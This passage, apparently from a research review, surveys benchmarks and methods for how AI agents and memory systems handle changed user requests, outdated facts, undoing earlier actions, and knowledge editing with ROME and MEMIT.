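Zou and colleagues also moved the interruption to 20%, 40% and 80% of the way through the task. They conclude that larger models benefit from later interruptions because they can reuse completed work, while smaller models do worse. Opus fits this pattern, as its success rate rose from 47% at the earliest position to 57% at the latest, while Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42%. The published scores for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on all five websites at three of the four positions, which is almost certainly a copying error, so the evidence about small models is thin.

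An added requirement hardly changed the average number of actions, but it made models write more. Haiku's output rose from 3,896 to 5,595 tokens per task and Opus's from 1,635 to 1,773. Revisions and retractions often shortened runs. After a revision, Opus used 1,976 tokens instead of 2,761 and 12 actions instead of 16. The baseline agent spends its whole run on a faulty request and may keep searching for something that doesn't exist, so these reductions don't mean that interruptions save work in general. On revision tasks that Opus failed with or without the update, it used twice as many tokens as on those it completed only with the update.

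In another experiment, the opening request needed up to three updates of mixed types. Opus succeeded in 5% of tasks with no update, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek improved from 5% to 21% with two updates and gained nothing from the third. Success rises largely because each update supplies information the agent needs. It is fairer to compare the 42% Opus reached after three updates with the 52% to 55% it reached when a single message completed the request. The final tasks are the same, so piecing them together from several changes seems to be harder.

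None of these interruptions invalidates the agent's earlier progress. In one example, the agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In a failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, then reported the times for the wrong route. It needed to retype only that field. No task requires the agent to cancel an order or restore something it has deleted.

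### Requests that change before the agent acts

Several newer tests separate the two difficulties by letting the user finish changing the request before the agent makes any lasting changes. In SpecPath, where replaced and cancelled requirements did not lower average success, Wu and colleagues also gave each agent a fresh copy of the program, so code written for an earlier version of the request could not interfere. Rewording the direct request or adding neutral messages lowered average success by 3 to 4 points, which could be due to chance. Some runs failed because they ran out of time. When 41 runs that had hit the 20-minute limit were given 40 minutes instead, 32 produced a valid result, and 26 of those succeeded. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a set-up closer to ordinary work, in which the agent's own code stays in place as each new requirement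 arrives.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found much larger losses. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, turns 125 tasks in programming, maths, database queries, summarising and function calls into conversations where the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if following it would change the grade. In September 2026, eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when given the final request in one message, but 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations, a loss of 34 to 45 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%.

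The length of the conversation explains little of this drop. In a control, the user gave the final request at the start and then sent as many neutral messages as the changing conversations had. The average score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a single message and 0.47 with the changes. But the model in the control also didn't have to piece the request together, which Laban and colleagues found lowers performance even without revisions. This may be why scores fell so much more here than in Tack and colleagues' maths and database tasks, where revisions lowered GPT 5.5's score by two or three points.

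The effect was weaker when the model had to act. In 100 simulated delivery, shopping and travel tasks, Qwen3.5-122B's partial-credit score fell by 0.10 when the request changed, but the model fully completed as many tasks as it did without a change. This drop disappeared when the user restated the final request at the end. A smaller model's accuracy on function calls rose slightly, from 66% to 70%, as Zhang and colleagues added more changes. A common error on these calls was to put the new value in the wrong slot, which is a different mistake from keeping the old value.

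Models can lose more accuracy when a user adds requirements than when the user replaces them. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, with rules that real users had given chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns." With one fixed rule, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added a second and third rule, it fell by 63%. When the user replaced the rule, accuracy returned to its starting level each time, then declined faster than before. However, the judge checked only the current rules, so a reply that obeyed both the new rule and the old one would count as correct.

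Travel-planning agents face the same tension between taking in a change and keeping the rest of the plan. In Trip+, Chen and colleagues had agents write schedules down to the minute for trips to 40 Chinese cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 90% of the cases in which bad weather or a closure required a new plan, but its new plans scored only 0.60 for dealing with the disruption and 0.77 for keeping the traveller's other requirements. In the longest conversations, the score for including the latest change dropped to 0.41 at a turn with an ambiguous request. These agents only wrote plans, so they could replace a schedule without having to cancel tickets.

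### Old items left in the cart

The most direct evidence on undoing earlier actions comes from *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, November 2026), which tests recent models. It simulates people who wear smart glasses and ask an agent to shop, save videos or bookmark places. The agent sees video from the glasses and works on imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. When the request changes, whatever the agent has already put in the cart or the saved list stays there. To succeed, the agent must finish with everything the user now wants and nothing else.

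In 142 of the 200 main tasks, the user adjusts, extends, replaces or withdraws part of the request. GPT-6.1 Terra completed 89% of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash 76% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 69%. In a control condition that InterruptBench lacks, the agent received the same video and all of the user's messages before it started. Scores in the two conditions differed by at most 4 points for the six main models, so receiving changes during the task did little harm on average.

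That is probably because most changes came early, before the agent had selected anything. Chen and colleagues therefore ran 98 of the tasks in two ways, with the change arriving either mid-task, after two or three steps on average, or once the agent had finished.

| Model | Change during the work | Change after finishing | Tasks failed only in the second case | Of these, right item found but an old one left |
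|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 90% | 82% | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% | 53% | 26 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45% | 30% | 24 | 11 |

In 35 of the 60 failures, the agent understood the new request and met it, but did not remove what it had selected for the old one. For example, DeepSeek had saved a lesson on ironing T-shirts when the user asked instead for a tutorial on operating the iron. It saved a suitable tutorial at its ninth step and stopped at its tenth, leaving the first lesson on the list. A probe or a question about the current request would probably not have revealed the failure.

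Agents in the second condition had fewer steps left, because both conditions had a limit of 20 steps. This can't explain the ironing case, where DeepSeek stopped with half its steps unused. Chance accounts for some failures, since 17 tasks showed the opposite pattern and succeeded only when the change came late. The strict scoring also treats an extra saved video, which few people would mind, the same as an extra item in a shopping cart, which costs money.

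Agents could often correct a finished selection. In the main test, when the agent had met the initial request and then had to change something, Terra succeeded in 28 of 31 runs and DeepSeek in 17 of 23. Both did at least as well in these runs as in those where they had selected nothing yet. The tasks in these runs were probably easier, since the agent had already solved the first version, and some required only an extra item. The results suggest that current agents can undo simple actions but don't reliably check whether they need to.

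### Actions that are hard to take back

Customer-service tests include actions with more lasting effects than adding an item to a cart, which one click can undo. In τ-bench, a simulated customer of a shop or an airline talks to an agent that can change a database of orders and bookings. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The successor to τ-bench, *τ²-Bench* (2025), lets the customer change the shared state as well.

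A changed request can be easy or impossible to carry out depending on what the agent has already done, as a case in *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) shows. A customer wants to exchange a bottle for a larger one and a desk lamp for a dimmer one, and the agent submits the exchange straight away. The customer then asks for a return, but the shop's system no longer allows one because the exchange has changed the order's status. In a second conversation, with a different agent, the customer changes the request before the agent has submitted anything, and the return goes through. The two conversations developed differently, so they don't show that the second agent was better.

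Such cases arise by accident, and τ-bench has no separate score for them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and notes that τ-bench checks whether an action was correct, not whether an agent could trace and undo a wrong one. Existing tests of recovery tend to begin with a technical problem. *UndoBench* (2026), for instance, has 36 business workflows and 36 scenarios in which something fails before, during or after a change to an outside system. An agent that can handle a failed payment may still not notice when the user no longer wants a payment that went through.

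Zhai and colleagues propose the *Revision Absorber*, which finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and returns to the point just before it. It then reverses or compensates for the later actions where it can, and replans the rest. If an agent booked a venue at step six of twelve and the user changes the date, the agent keeps the first five steps. Going back further would waste more work and require more compensation, and stopping later would leave the conflict in place.

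The method was tested in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, an older model, on simulated event planning, travel booking and report publishing. The results were about as good as those from restarting the task, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

The method has two weaknesses. It can undo later actions that were still valid, such as an order for name badges that don't show the date. It also searches for conflicts only among compensable and irreversible actions. Adding something to a cart is reversible, so a change of product would not make the agent go back, and the old item would stay in the cart unless the new plan removed it. The agents in EgoUseBench made this mistake.

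Developers can also make more actions reversible. *AgentRewind* (2026) records an agent's file changes at checkpoints so it can later undo edits, restore deleted files and remove new ones. For actions outside the agent's own files, such as submitting an exchange, Zhai and colleagues suggest postponing the irreversible steps. If the agent had asked the customer "Anything else to change?" before submitting the exchange, the return would still have been possible.

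## Facts that change between sessions

An assistant that someone has used for months can't easily reread every old conversation before it replies, so many assistants rely on external memory. They write notes during or after each session. When the user later asks something, a search program picks the notes that best match the question and puts them in the context. The model answers from these notes without seeing the original conversations.

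Suppose a user mentions in March that they live in Seattle. In September they ask for help setting up the electricity in a new flat in Portland, and in October they ask for a gym near home. The assistant can miss the move at each step. When it writes its notes in September, it may save the electricity question without marking "lives in Seattle" as outdated, because the user never said they had moved. In October, a search of the notes may return only the Seattle note, which resembles a question about home more closely than the electricity note does. Even if the search returns both notes, the model may recommend gyms in Seattle.

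Memory systems differ in what they do with a replaced fact. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) distinguish two approaches. Some systems keep every note and leave the answering model to choose among them. Others, such as Mem0, overwrite or delete the old note, so they can't restore it after a mistaken update. Graphiti, the memory software behind the Zep service, keeps the old fact and records when it was valid.

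### Updates that never reach the notes

Much of the evidence comes from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Of these, 78 are knowledge-update questions, in which the user states a fact in one session and changes it in a later one. A short version of the test contains only the sessions needed for the answer, usually two, while a longer version places them among about 48 sessions.

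*Supersede* (Patel, June 2026) used the short version to compare two ways of answering the 78 questions. The model either read the full sessions or answered from notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session.

| Model | Full conversation | Own notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly from the full conversation but incorrectly from notes, and one question the other way around. It had little trouble understanding the updates, so most of its errors came from maintaining the notes.

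Patel treats this as a problem specific to changed facts, but the experiment doesn't compare them with facts that stayed the same. Three hundred characters is only about 50 words, and any fact might get lost in notes that short. One of GPT-5.4's errors was a lost fact. When asked where Rachel had moved, the model answered that it had no information about her, although the correct answer was "the suburbs". Patel doesn't report how many of the errors gave the old value instead.

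Patel also concludes that a larger memory doesn't help, but tested this with only 25 questions on GPT-4.1 mini, and not on GPT-5.4. With a 300-character memory, the model answered 17 of the 25 correctly in the short version and 7 in the long one. With about 7,150 characters in the long version, it again answered 7 correctly, because it got four more questions right but missed four it had answered correctly before. A sample this small can't rule out a true improvement of 20 percentage points. The long version also required the model to rewrite its notes about 48 times instead of twice, which gave it many more chances to drop the fact, whatever the memory size.

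There is less public evidence about memory in commercial assistants. According to Patel, OpenAI reported in 2026 that ChatGPT's memory successfully updated outdated information in 75.1% of cases on an internal test, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI has not released the test.

### Changes the user never states

In the gym example, the user never says that they have left Seattle. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 400 such scenarios, in which a later statement makes an earlier one outdated without openly contradicting it. The two statements appear in separate sessions within a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

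The scenarios contain two kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, both statements concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In an indirect conflict, a change in one fact affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions having broken a leg. Chao and colleagues ask three questions about each scenario:

| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the change | Does the user still commute by cycling? |
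| Whether it rejects an outdated assumption | Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan? |
| Whether it adapts its advice | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? |

The next table gives the results from May 2026. Each cell gives the score for direct conflicts, then the score for indirect ones. The systems in the last three rows answered from external memory, and the others read the history itself.

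| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the assumption | Adapts its advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
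| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Models often recognised a change when asked about it but answered as if the old fact still held when the question assumed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on direct conflicts fell from 92% on the first kind of question to 30% on the second.

Some of the low scores probably reflect strict grading. A person with a broken leg might still want a maintenance plan for their bike, so a model that simply provides one has done little harm. Some scenarios are also open to interpretation. In one, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. Chao and colleagues count this as evidence that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on a trip. Experts reviewed the scenarios,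 and the automatic grader agreed with people 95.8% of the time, but graders can agree on a scenario that has more than one reasonable reading.

LightMem was the best of the existing memory systems, and Chao and colleagues traced its errors through each step. When LightMem wrote a new note, the corresponding old one was among the three most similar notes 60.5% of the time, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. When someone then asked whether the old fact still held, the search ranked the old note first in 88.2% of cases and the new one first in 5.2%. The new note was usually among the 20 retrieved, yet the model answered 56.1% of those questions incorrectly. When questions assumed the old fact, the model failed 99% of the time, even when the new note had been retrieved.

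CUPMEM, a prototype by the same team, settles conflicts when it writes a note. It sorts facts about the user into fixed categories and looks for older notes that a new one might affect, including notes in other categories. A model then keeps each older note, marks it as outdated, replaces it, or records that the current value is unknown. If the user breaks a leg, for example, CUPMEM can mark the cycling commute as outdated even if the user hasn't said how they will get to work instead. Later answers use only the notes that are still active, and CUPMEM blocks assumptions that depend on outdated ones.

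CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, mostly through the first two kinds of question. It was much less successful at adapting advice, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did better by reading the whole history. The benchmark can't show whether CUPMEM marks too many notes as outdated. Every question that tests assumptions contains a false assumption, so a system that rejected all assumptions would do very well on those questions.

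### Old and new notes in the same search results

In STALE, a system may fail because it doesn't understand that a fact has changed. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests retrieval with changes that the system doesn't have to infer. The benchmark, published in November 2026, uses 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for or who owned a company. Murshed gives the example of a memory that first records the cyclist Peter Sagan as riding for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. The question "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" matches both statements about equally well. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, similarity search ranked an old version first 53% of the time.

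Moving the newer of the two best matches to the top almost solved this problem, but it didn't reliably improve the answers. The table shows how often the current version ranked first and how often two models answered correctly from the five best results. The last two columns give the models' accuracy when each statement included its year.

| What the search returns | Current version first | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen with years | GLM with years |
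|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Best matches, newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| All versions of the fact, newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Newest version only | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The methods in the last two rows returned the same first result for every question, yet Qwen's accuracy differed by 65.6 points, so the old versions further down the list must have caused the difference. Without years, Qwen could only use position to tell which version was newer. It may have treated the last one as the newest, since putting newer results first lowered accuracy by 22.9 points but raised it by 13.9 when the list was reversed. The low scores therefore reflect the memory system's omission of dates more than a weakness in the model. Adding the year was enough to raise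 accuracy with ordinary search results to about 96%, which makes it the simplest of the remedies.

Labels that show which fact is newer don't always stop smaller models from answering with the old one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used the conflict questions in MemoryAgentBench. This test gives a model a long list of numbered facts, with a statement that higher numbers are newer. Many of the later facts are false in the real world. For example, an early fact may be that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one that Thomas Kyd did, which makes Kyd the correct answer.

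Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the search returned 512 tokens of text instead of 64, although the newest fact was always among the results. Poikarayil and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B four statements for each of 74 questions. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones. When the old fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 wrong answers gave the old value.

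This is good evidence that the old statement caused the errors, but not that its age was the reason. Beaumarchais did write the play, so the models may have answered from what they had learned in training. This could also explain why the slightly larger Qwen2.5-14B did much better on StaleBench, where the newer statements were true.

The number of times a fact changes also affects accuracy. Qin and Lu gave Qwen3-4B notes about household objects that moved between one and eight times, mixed with notes about other objects. After eight moves, the model's accuracy on the object's current location was 25% with unlabelled search results and 64.3% when each note had a number showing when it arrived. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when the model received only that object's notes, in the order they arrived. Developers who use a small model should therefore sort the retrieved notes by date as well as label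 them.

### What it costs to keep only the newest version

Keeping only the newest version of a fact looks best in the last row of the StaleBench table, but the system must first recognise that two notes concern the same fact. Murshed found that systems relying on exact names returned the current version first 97.2% of the time when every note repeated the full name, but only 16.9% of the time when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. With short forms, comparing the meaning of whole sentences, a common method in memory systems, worked in 51.3% of cases. Approximate name matching reached 71.4%, or 83.1% if the system also applied it to the question.

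A model can delete unrelated information if it matches a new statement to the wrong note. Murshed tested a method called ERASE, in which a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five existing notes closest to each new one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, the search returned the current version first for 95.3% of 150 facts. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B also deleted notes about people the new statement hadn't mentioned, and the search returned no version of 13.3% of the facts.

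Existing products can also fail to use the updates they detect. Graphiti marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search did not use those marks and returned the current version first only 34.7% of the time. Ranking valid facts first raised that rate to 83.3%. The newer of two Mem0 releases no longer had the step for deciding whether a new note should update an old one.

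### Letting a rule decide

If notes carry dates, a program can pick the newest one without using a model. Reddy and Challaram (2026) argued for this in a paper first titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. In their system, a model lists every retrieved statement that answers the question, and a line of code selects the one with the highest number. On MemoryAgentBench's simpler conflict questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 67.2% when it answered directly and 78% with this method.

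A further comparison weakened the argument for the rule. When the model picked the newest statement from the list, it scored 76%, only two points below the code, so most of the improvement came from listing the candidates before choosing. Reddy and Challaram revised their conclusion in August 2026 and retitled the paper *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*. The rule still has practical advantages because it always gives the same result and is easy to check.

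MemoryAgentBench also favours rules by design. Under its instructions, the newest fact counts as correct, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) showed in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* that a program with no language model could answer 80.25% of the 800 conflict questions by applying this rule. They also found 67 questions whose official answers depend on facts that later entries in the list had replaced. In one, the list first gives New Delhi as the capital of India and later gives Grosseto, yet the official answer is New Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.7% on the questions the program had solved but only 10.4% on these 67. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a system failed to use the updated facts.

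The newest note is often the wrong basis for an answer in ordinary conversation. The first four cases below follow examples by Qin and Lu, and the last follows one from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*

| Situation | What the newest note gives | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A runner asks for their previous 5K record | The new record | Give the one before it |
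| A user asks how many films they have watched | The latest film | Count all of them |
| A client raises a budget from $30,000 to $50,000, then calls the $50,000 an error | A retraction without a new figure | Return to $30,000 |
| Two messages name different meeting rooms, and nothing shows which is right | The room mentioned last | Keep both until the user settles it |
| A team plans to hire five people because of its workload, and the workload changes | Five people | Calculate the number again |

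Such cases are common enough to cancel the rule's advantage on LongMemEval. Reddy and Challaram's system got 26 of 45 knowledge-update questions right by picking the newest date, compared with 29 when the model answered directly. The difference could be due to chance. Of the five questions that only the direct method solved, one asked about an earlier state, one required adding up information over time, and three were yes-or-no questions, which the system answered by repeating the fact.

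Qin and Lu found a similar trade-off when they removed older statements from the search results. On the 78 knowledge-update questions in the long version of LongMemEval, old-value errors fell from 23.6% to 10.9%, but accuracy also fell, from 69.2% to 65.4%. Among the full set of 500 questions, accuracy on those that required adding things up fell from 29.3% to 15.2%, because the method mistook separate events for updates of the same fact.

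An older statement may also still be true after a later one contradicts it. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on true updates, false later statements that should not replace a stable fact, and preferences that apply only in some circumstances. LangMem scored highest on true updates, with 49.7%, but only 19.4% on false statements and 15.6% on conditional preferences. MemOS scored highest on those two, with 43.8% and 84.5%. A system that readily accepts updates can therefore be worse at keeping facts that are still true. Sometimes the notes contain nothing that settles the conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 conflicts that no fixed priority rule can resolve, such as a habit that the user keeps dropping and taking up again.

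### Dividing the work

Models also make mistakes when facts change between sessions. Fan and colleagues wrote 234 conversations in which simple strategies, such as trusting the most recent mention, fail. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, answered 14.9% of the questions correctly from the full history. Fan and colleagues' own system, StateMem, raised this to 36.3%. Marking replaced facts produced the largest single improvement, from 17.4% to 29.8%. These figures probably overstate StateMem's accuracy, because its rules resemble the ones used to write the test. In the longer conversations, tracking which facts depend on others made StateMem 12.5 points less accurate in cases where the earlier decision still stood.

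Several designs combine the two approaches, using dates to order two notes and a model to judge how they are related. In Qin and Lu's system, P-Mem, the model decides whether a new statement replaces the old one, disputes it, withdraws it or settles an earlier dispute. P-Mem never deletes the old value, so a later retraction can restore it. In tests where it had recorded a mistaken update, P-Mem recovered the earlier value every time, while a version that deleted old values never did. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which a model judges each pair of notes from three angles and retires the older one only if most of the judgements agree.

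A system can also use fixed rules and leave doubtful cases undecided. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that such a system made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another than a system that always keeps the latest statement. The rule-based system also decided fewer cases, so someone still has to resolve the rest.

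Settling conflicts while writing notes helps most when an answer combines several facts, because the model doesn't have to choose between versions at each step. On MemoryAgentBench's shortest list, P-Mem scored 95% and a store of numbered notes 94% on questions about one fact, but 41% and 14% on questions that required a chain of facts. The advantage disappeared on LongMemEval's natural conversations, where answering only from the settled values gave 52.6% accuracy and a 33.3% rate of old-value errors. The small model that wrote the notes often missed updates mentioned in passing, such as when a runner said they wanted to beat their record of 25:50 without ever having announced that record.

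A memory system needs to keep old values for questions about the past, but returning them with every answer can again lead the model to mistake them for current ones. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system that returned separate dated versions put the old values back in the model's context and answered 72 of 81 questions correctly, compared with 79 for one that described the history in prose.

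## Corrections that contradict training or another source

Most of the revisions so far concern things the user knows best, such as the day of their own meeting, so an assistant can usually accept them. It needs more care when a new statement contradicts a document, the model's earlier answer or what the model learned in training, because the new statement may be wrong. A user who says that the United Kingdom has a new prime minister may know about a change since the model's training, but a user who says that seven times eight is 54 has made a mistake.

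### Changing a fact in the weights

*Knowledge editing* means changing a particular fact that a model learned in training, either by altering its weights or by stating the new fact in the prompt. Both methods take much less computation than training the model again.

ROME, a method from 2022, alters the weights. Each transformer layer contains a feedforward network, which processes every position separately after the attention step, and these networks work somewhat like lookup tables for facts. When the model reads "the United Kingdom", a weight matrix $W$ in one of them turns an input $x$, which represents the country, into an output $Wx$ that helps the model name the prime minister. ROME looks for an output $y^*$ that would make the model name Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson, then changes the matrix so that $x$ produces it:

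$$W'=W+\frac{(y^*-Wx)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}x}$$

Multiplying both sides by $x$ gives $W'x=y^*$. Any input at right angles to $u$ produces the same output as before, and ROME sets the direction of $u$ so that the change disturbs other facts as little as possible. A later method, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers to edit many facts at once.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested whether such edits also change the answers that depend on them. Replacing Johnson with Sunak should affect two questions:

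| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the British prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |

The edit changes only who holds the office. To answer the second question, the model has to link the office to Sunak and Sunak to his wife.

The main test used 3,000 questions that link two to four facts, with made-up edits such as moving the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), could recall each original fact separately. It got credit for a question if it answered any one of three wordings correctly.

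| Method | Edited facts recalled | Linked questions right | Linked questions right, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | n/a | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

GPT-J could usually repeat an edited fact but seldom reason from it. The gap was larger for real changes, such as new heads of government. After editing with MEMIT, the model recalled all of these changes but correctly answered only 0.3% of the questions that depended on them. Before the edit, it had given the original answers to 34.3% of those questions.

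Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the edits in external memory. The model splits a question into steps, answers each one provisionally, and checks the answer against the most similar stored edit. GPT-J answered 38.9% of the made-up cases correctly when the memory held only the edits for one question, almost the same share as before editing. It answered 14.2% correctly when the memory held the edits for all 3,000 questions, so the method depends heavily on finding the right edit.

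Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, looked for a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits, including one that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Question after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | The answer should now include Prince |
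| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | The answer should include Carminowe's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer should include Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | The answer should include Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Is Tyka Nelson Prince's sibling? | The answer should still be yes |
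| Who is Prince's mother? | The answer should stay the same |

Three weight-editing methods did poorly on most of these tests in five models. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best overall but still left many errors. The prompt probably worked better because the model can attend to a sentence in its context at any step of its reasoning, while a weight edit changes what the model retrieves in one particular way.

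*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly after a ROME edit but only 12.5% of linked ones. The paper attributes this gap to ROME editing the place where the model stores a fact but not the connections through which it uses the fact. A method that also edits these connections reduced the gap from 49 percentage points to about 25.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scored 9.4% higher than the best earlier one on 200 MQuAKE questions with Llama 3 8B, and 15.8% higher on questions that link four facts. The score only measures whether the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, which is easier than producing the new answer.

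Stating a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will reason from it either. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), weight edits and prompt edits both usually changed how GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B answered questions about the fact itself, but accuracy on linked questions remained much lower. The gap was larger in weaker models, so it is probably smaller in current assistants.

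### Consequences within a conversation

Revising a plan or an invoice can also require further changes, and the user has often told the model what depends on what. Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, tested whether models find these dependencies. The benchmark, RevPropBench, contains 150 conversations in which a user builds up a record, such as an itinerary, an invoice or a project schedule, and then changes one entry. The model has to make every other edit that follows from the change and no unnecessary ones.

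In one conversation, the user plans a trip that begins on 14 May, then moves the start to 17 May.

| Entry | What the user originally said | Old date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight | Two days after the trip begins | 16 May | 19 May |
| Hotel check-in | Three days after the trip begins | 17 May | 20 May |
| Reminder to call the hotel | One day before check-in | 16 May | 19 May |

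The record contains only the dates, so someone who read it without the conversation couldn't tell whether the flight should move with the trip or whether the user had already bought a ticket for 16 May.

Kikuta tested six models on 120 of the conversations, with records of 10, 50 or 100 entries. A task counted as completed only if the whole updated record was correct. When the models were given both the conversation and the finished record, they completed between 68.3% and 93.0% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini scored highest. Most errors were missed edits.

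The conversation helped less than the trip example suggests. GPT-5.4 mini completed 90.7% of the tasks from the record alone, so it could usually guess the dependencies. Qwen3.5-122B benefited more from the conversation, completing 81.7% of the tasks with the record alone and 90.3% with both.

Having a model produce four versions and then choose one raised completion rates by 3.3 to 12.5 points. Keeping only the edits that appeared in all five of a model's attempts lowered the rates by 13 to 21 points, because this discarded correct edits that appeared in only some attempts.

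These figures apply to cases with a single right answer. A real traveller might want to keep the dinner reservation whatever happens to the rest of the trip, so the assistant would have to ask. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the reference edits, and one person checked them.

### When a document contradicts training

A *knowledge conflict* arises when the text a model is given disagrees with what it learned in training. Either source can be wrong. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) examined whether models consider how likely a fact is to change. A model should probably believe a news report that a baseball player has joined a new team, since players often move, but it has good reason to doubt a document that gives a different birthplace for the same player.

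Wallat and colleagues collected 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, after most of the tested models had finished training, and a similar number of facts that don't change. They gave the models a short paragraph about each fact and asked a question. The most relevant cases here are true paragraphs about facts that changed and false paragraphs about facts that don't change.

| Model | Gives the new answer after a true update | Gives the false answer after a false claim about a fixed fact | Knows the fixed fact without a paragraph | Still gives it after the false claim |
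|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 83.2% | 94.0% | 33.9% | 5.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.5% | 91.3% | 38.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 87.2% | 42.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 57.8% | 57.0% | 33.6% |

Five of the six reasoning models tested followed false claims about fixed facts more often than true updates. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, followed true updates more often, but only by six points. A model that took into account whether a fact can change would follow true updates often (first column) and false claims about fixed facts rarely (second column).

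Lack of knowledge explains part of this. Qwen3-8B had learned fewer than half of the fixed facts, and a model that never learned where a player was born has little basis for rejecting what a paragraph says. But the false paragraphs also replaced many answers it would otherwise have got right, lowering its accuracy from 42.8% to 11.4%.

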